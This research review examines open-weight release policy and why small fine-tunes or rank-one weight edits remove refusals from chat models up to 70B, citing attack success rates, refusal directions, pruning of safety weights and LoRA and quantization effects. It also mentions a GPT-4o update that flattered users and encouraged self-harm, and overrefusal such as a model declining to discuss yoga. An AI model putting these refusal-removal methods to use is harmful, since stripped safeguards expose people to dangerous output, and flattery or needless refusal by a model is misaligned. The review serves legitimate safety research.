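Open weights have benefits that a closed service cannot fully replace. Casper and colleagues write that open weights let more people do research and spread power more widely, and that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Most of the experiments on harmful fine-tuning, including those on defences, depended on released weights. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without strong open models a few laboratories would control the expertise, and everyone else would be less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology. Every model reflects its makers' assumptions, which others can inspect and revise when the weights are open. OpenAI gives the example of health care in poorer countries, where cost and privacy may rule out a commercial service.

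The main argument for testing modified versions before release is that nobody can take a release back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which by early 2026 had over 3 million downloads a month, as Casper and colleagues note. They also count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Altered open image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

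In cybersecurity, it is uncertain even whether capable open models do more good or harm, because defenders can use them to find and repair flaws and attackers can use them to exploit flaws that haven't been repaired yet. Thinking Machines Lab mentions Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag holds, open models would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. The conclusion that gpt-oss was harmless enough in 2025 doesn't establish whether an open model that capable would be.

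Testing is compatible with open release as long as the results are reassuring, as they were for gpt-oss and Inkling. The harder disagreement is over the standard for judging risk. Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already download. That standard is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available, but it lets the least cautious developer set the baseline for all the others. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without any change to the model itself. OpenAI cites those models' results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not advance the state of the art.

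If every new open model were 3% more capable of harm than the best before it, each developer could call its increase minor, but after ten releases the total increase would be 34%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. To apply an absolute standard, a developer must set a fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's High level, and be willing to withhold a model that crosses it even when a competitor has already released a similar one.

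Any company that can pretrain a large model can afford the simpler form of the test, which is to remove the model's refusals and then measure its knowledge, though few developers could afford to imitate an attacker with a million-dollar budget.

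## Why a small update is enough, and whether that holds at 70B

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons to make Llama 2-Chat helpful and safe, yet training on a hundred harmful examples removed most of the 7B version's refusals. Researchers have three main explanations for why so little training is enough: refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's internal activity, on a small part of its weights, or on the first few words of each answer. These explanations are compatible, but only the first has direct evidence from 70B models.

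### One direction in the model's activity

For every token, each layer of a chat model passes on a list of numbers, 8,192 in Llama 2 70B. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers, and the list for a given token can contain more or less of it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from 1.8B to 72B, including Llama 2-Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have declined, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga might be dangerous.

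Direct weight editing, which Volkov and Dombrowski's team tested on Llama 3, builds on this finding. The edit changes each affected matrix by a matrix of rank one, the lowest possible, so even the smallest LoRA adapter could make the same change to a matrix it adapts. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70B model at under $5. MMLU scores changed by only 0.1 points in both Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

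They also measured attack success rates on 159 *HarmBench* prompts, with and without each model's default system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
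| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with it the edited models still resisted most requests. Whoever runs an open-weight model can change that prompt, so the last column better shows how much protection refusal training gives. In that column, Llama 2-Chat 70B complied with 27 fewer prompts than the 7B model, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. But the 13B model complied slightly less often than the 70B model, and the largest Qwen model was the most compliant of its family. The table does not consistently show that refusal is harder to remove from larger models.

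The 62.9% for Llama 2-Chat 70B is well below the near-total compliance that Lermen and colleagues achieved with LoRA. The prompts and judges differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that training removes more than this one direction. In Llama 3, Volkov measured 94% for edited models at both 8B and 70B. Arditi and colleagues claim to prove only that such a direction exists, not that their method is the best way to find it, so a better choice of direction might also have raised the Llama 2 figure.

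### More than one direction

Later work found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ whose mixtures

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

all control refusal. They found such sets, which they call cones, with up to five dimensions. An attacker doesn't have to remove all five, because removing a single mixture can already suppress refusals. The extra dimensions are mostly extra ways to succeed.

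However, some directions seem to act separately. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions worked better than removing one of them, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single direction that the earlier method finds. Refusal in that model therefore has several parts, and one direction captures most but not all of them.

Larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to support cones with more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that wider models have more room for distinct directions. The 14B model has a width of 5,120, compared with 1,536 for the 1.5B model. They tested no model larger than 14B.

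Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models of 7B to 9B, from refusing hate speech to declining questions that lack necessary information. Each kind had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left roughly 30–50% of non-safety refusals. A single direction is therefore still a good approximation for harmful requests, at least in models of this size.

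### A small part of the weights, but not the only part

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B that matter for refusals but not for general ability. These made up about 3% of the total. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, down from 58%. That loss could be larger than it sounds, because guessing would score about 38%.

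The team also measured the safety-critical part in ranks, the unit that limits a LoRA update, and found that it took up fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in a matrix, or about 2.5%. In one case, a change of rank six at most made the 7B model comply with 71% of the test prompts, while its accuracy stayed at 58%. *LSSF* (2026) supports the idea of a low-rank safety component in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reports that adding this component to the model preserved its refusals across several kinds of fine-tuning.

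Freezing these weights only partly protects the model, which suggests that other weights matter too. Wei and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless instructions. With ten training examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights cut the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With a hundred examples, it cut the rate only from 94% to 89%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found much the same for whole layers. In six models of 7B to 14B, they identified the layers up to the point where restoring the original activity also restored refusals. They then froze these layers, which were at least half of each model, and repeated the training. After a hundred harmful examples, the models refused at most 3% of the test prompts. A second judge rated fewer of the answers unsafe than without the freeze, partly because more of them came with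 legal or ethical warnings. Training had still removed the refusals by changing the remaining layers. A small update is enough partly because many different small updates can remove refusals.

### The first words of an answer

Refusals also tend to begin in the same few ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, report that Llama 2-Chat 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful prompts. To find out where safety training had changed the model, they compared its predictions with those of the base model at each position t in a harmful answer:

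D_t = Σ p_t(v) log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) ).

Here p_t(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v, q_t(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D_t is zero where the two models give the same probabilities. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, D_t was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Changing only the opening of an answer can make a model look safe. The Llama 2 base model, which has no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts. When its answers had to start with a stock refusal, the share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal's wording, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Conversely, the chat models often continued a harmful answer once it was under way.

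Harmful fine-tuning likewise changed the first tokens most. After only six training steps, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2-Chat 7B rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues found that limiting how far training can shift the opening tokens reduces the damage, but only someone who controls the training can impose that limit, so it cannot protect open weights.

Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training order that made models suppress harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 as standard training did. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the answer. This doesn't establish that their refusals are harder to train away, since fine-tuning can change the model's predictions at every position.

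Nobody seems to have repeated the token-by-token comparison at 70B. But stock phrases are common at that size too. Lermen's team found them in 95% of the unmodified 70B model's answers to RefusalBench.

### What the model still recognises

Harmful fine-tuning does not need to erase a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each original model and applied it unchanged after the attack. In models fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples, it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three base models without any refusal training scored between 91% and 94% on the same measure, so the ability comes mostly from pretraining.

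The attack shifted all the scores, so the original cut-off between harmful and harmless often failed. This may explain an apparently conflicting result in *SaLoRA* (2025), where a similar classifier lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy in each layer of Llama 2-Chat 7B after LoRA training. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) observed a similar shift during training. As ten harmful examples moved the activity of Llama 3.1 8B away from its refusal directions, the attack success rate rose.

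Recognition can also continue while a model is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that, at certain marker tokens, the internal signs of harm became clearer as the answer went on.

Models seem to learn what is harmful during pretraining, which is the difficult part, and refusal training then connects that knowledge to declining. Breaking the connection takes a much smaller change than removing the knowledge. This would explain why so few examples are enough, and it gives no reason to expect that a 70B model needs a larger change than a 7B model. But the evidence for this explanation comes from models of 14B and below.

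### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Up to 8B parameters, LoRA removes refusals about as well as full fine-tuning. In the tuned attacks by Hossain and colleagues, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.81 for LoRA and 0.82 for full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues used both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and neither left any refusals on their test prompts. A safety classifier rated 94–98% of the answers unsafe after LoRA and 96–98% after full fine-tuning. Both methods scored so close to the maximum that the Llama comparison could not have revealed a small difference between them.

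Research on the reverse task, training refusals into a model, also suggests that low-rank updates are enough. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that full fine-tuning changed most layers by matrices of fairly high rank, but that LoRA could add the refusals without those extra changes. Full fine-tuning evidently uses many directions because its rank is unconstrained, even though the task doesn't require them. Adding refusals is probably harder than removing them, since the model must learn when to decline, whereas an attacker only needs it to stop declining.

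Poorly chosen settings can create a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two on a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. At first, LoRA was about two percentage points behind. After a search for the best learning rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, averaged over 15 runs each. A chat model is a different case, but any comparison at 70B would also need a separate learning-rate search for each method.

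LoRA and full fine-tuning may differ more when the training data is harmless. In a test of image generators, *SPQR* (2025) found that LoRA generally damaged safety less than full fine-tuning, and that the damage grew with rank. A low-rank update may avoid accidental harm and still be large enough for deliberate harm, although results from image generators may not carry over to language models.

Lermen, Volkov, Bowen, Dombrowski and Hossain and their teams all used LoRA on models of about 70B parameters, but none reported full fine-tuning of the same model, so there is no direct comparison at that size. The nearest substitute is the comparison of LoRA on Llama 2-Chat 70B with full fine-tuning of the 13B version. It shows that LoRA is sufficient at 70B, but not whether full fine-tuning would need fewer examples or produce better answers.

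### Does quantization weaken the effect?

At 70B, training with 8-bit weights removed nearly all refusals from Llama 2-Chat, and training with 4-bit weights did the same to Llama 3. Storing the weights in 4 bits therefore does not prevent the attack, although the exact rates are not comparable because the model, training data, prompts and judge all differ.

There is also good reason to expect little effect, because QLoRA does not round the adapter, and Dettmers and colleagues found no loss on ordinary tasks in models up to 65B.

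The missing evidence is a 16-bit control that applies LoRA to the same 70B model with the same harmful data but unrounded weights. Dombrowski's team came closest. They quantized only the 405B model, and after fine-tuning it complied about as often as the 70B model. But the two models also differ in size, version and training software, and any of these differences could hide a small effect of quantization.

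A weakening might also be visible only with very little training, so refusal rates at the end of a long run might not show it. Rounding could weaken the original model's refusals before any training, which would make the attack seem more effective than it was. A fair test would also measure the unmodified model at each bit width.

### Does the rank needed grow with size?

At a fixed rank, doubling a model's width halves the share of its parameters that LoRA trains. The smaller share matters only if the change needed to remove refusals grows with the size of the matrices.

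The single direction suggests that it does not, since a change of rank one removed many refusals even at 70B and 72B. The cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues leave more room for growth. Removing k directions from a matrix's output changes the matrix by rank k at most. Suppose refusal in a model 5,120 wide had five separate parts, all of which an attacker had to remove, and that their number grew in proportion to width. Llama 2 70B would then need

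5 × 8,192 / 5,120 = 8,

and Llama 3.1 405B would need 16. Even under this pessimistic assumption, which goes beyond what the measurements support, adapters of ordinary rank would be large enough.

The adapter's capacity grows with the model, even though its share of the model's parameters falls. A rank-1 adapter on one square attention matrix per layer has about 262,000 parameters in Llama 2 7B and 1.3 million in the 70B model. The harmful examples contain the same amount of information in both cases, so at a fixed rank the larger model's adapter has five times as many parameters to store it.

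Updates may not use all the rank available. Lee and colleagues found that the two strongest directions of a harmful update to Llama 3.1 8B held about 60% of its squared size. After short training of part of the network, deleting the two strongest directions brought refusal rates back to between 76% and 100% in four models. The repair worked less well after longer or broader training, and it failed against an attacker who had prepared for it. Two directions can therefore be enough to remove refusals, but the damage can extend beyond them.

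Few experiments vary the rank directly. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that rank had only a slight effect when training refusals into Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody seems to have published a curve of refusal rate against rank for removing refusals at 70B.

### The missing experiment

One controlled experiment could answer all three questions. A team would take the 8B and 70B chat models from a single release and train both on the same harmful examples, once with full fine-tuning and otherwise with LoRA at several ranks and with 4-, 8- and 16-bit weights. Each method would need its own search for a good learning rate at each size, followed by several runs with different random seeds. If R is the refusal rate after a given amount of training, the quantity of interest for the first question is

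(R_LoRA − R_full at 70B) − (R_LoRA − R_full at 8B).

Suppose the gap in refusal rate between LoRA and full fine-tuning is measured at 8B and at 70B, and one gap is subtracted from the other. A result near zero would mean that LoRA compares with full fine-tuning as well at 70B as at 8B. The same calculation works for 4-bit against 16-bit weights and for low rank against high rank. The team would have to measure refusals throughout training, because almost every method ends with a refusal rate near zero.

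A comparison of model sizes or methods would also have to check that the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models of 1B to 8B on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge called many of these answers unsafe. If such failures were more common at one size or with one method, they could look like a difference in refusals. Reporting refusal, answer quality and general ability separately would avoid this.

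The LoRA runs would take little compute. Three bit widths, four ranks and five seeds make 60 runs at 70B, or 45 hours of training at the 45 minutes per run that Volkov reported, not counting any search for settings. The 16-bit runs would need at least two 80 GB GPUs instead of one. Full fine-tuning at 70B would need at least eleven, but the questions about bit width and rank can be answered without it.
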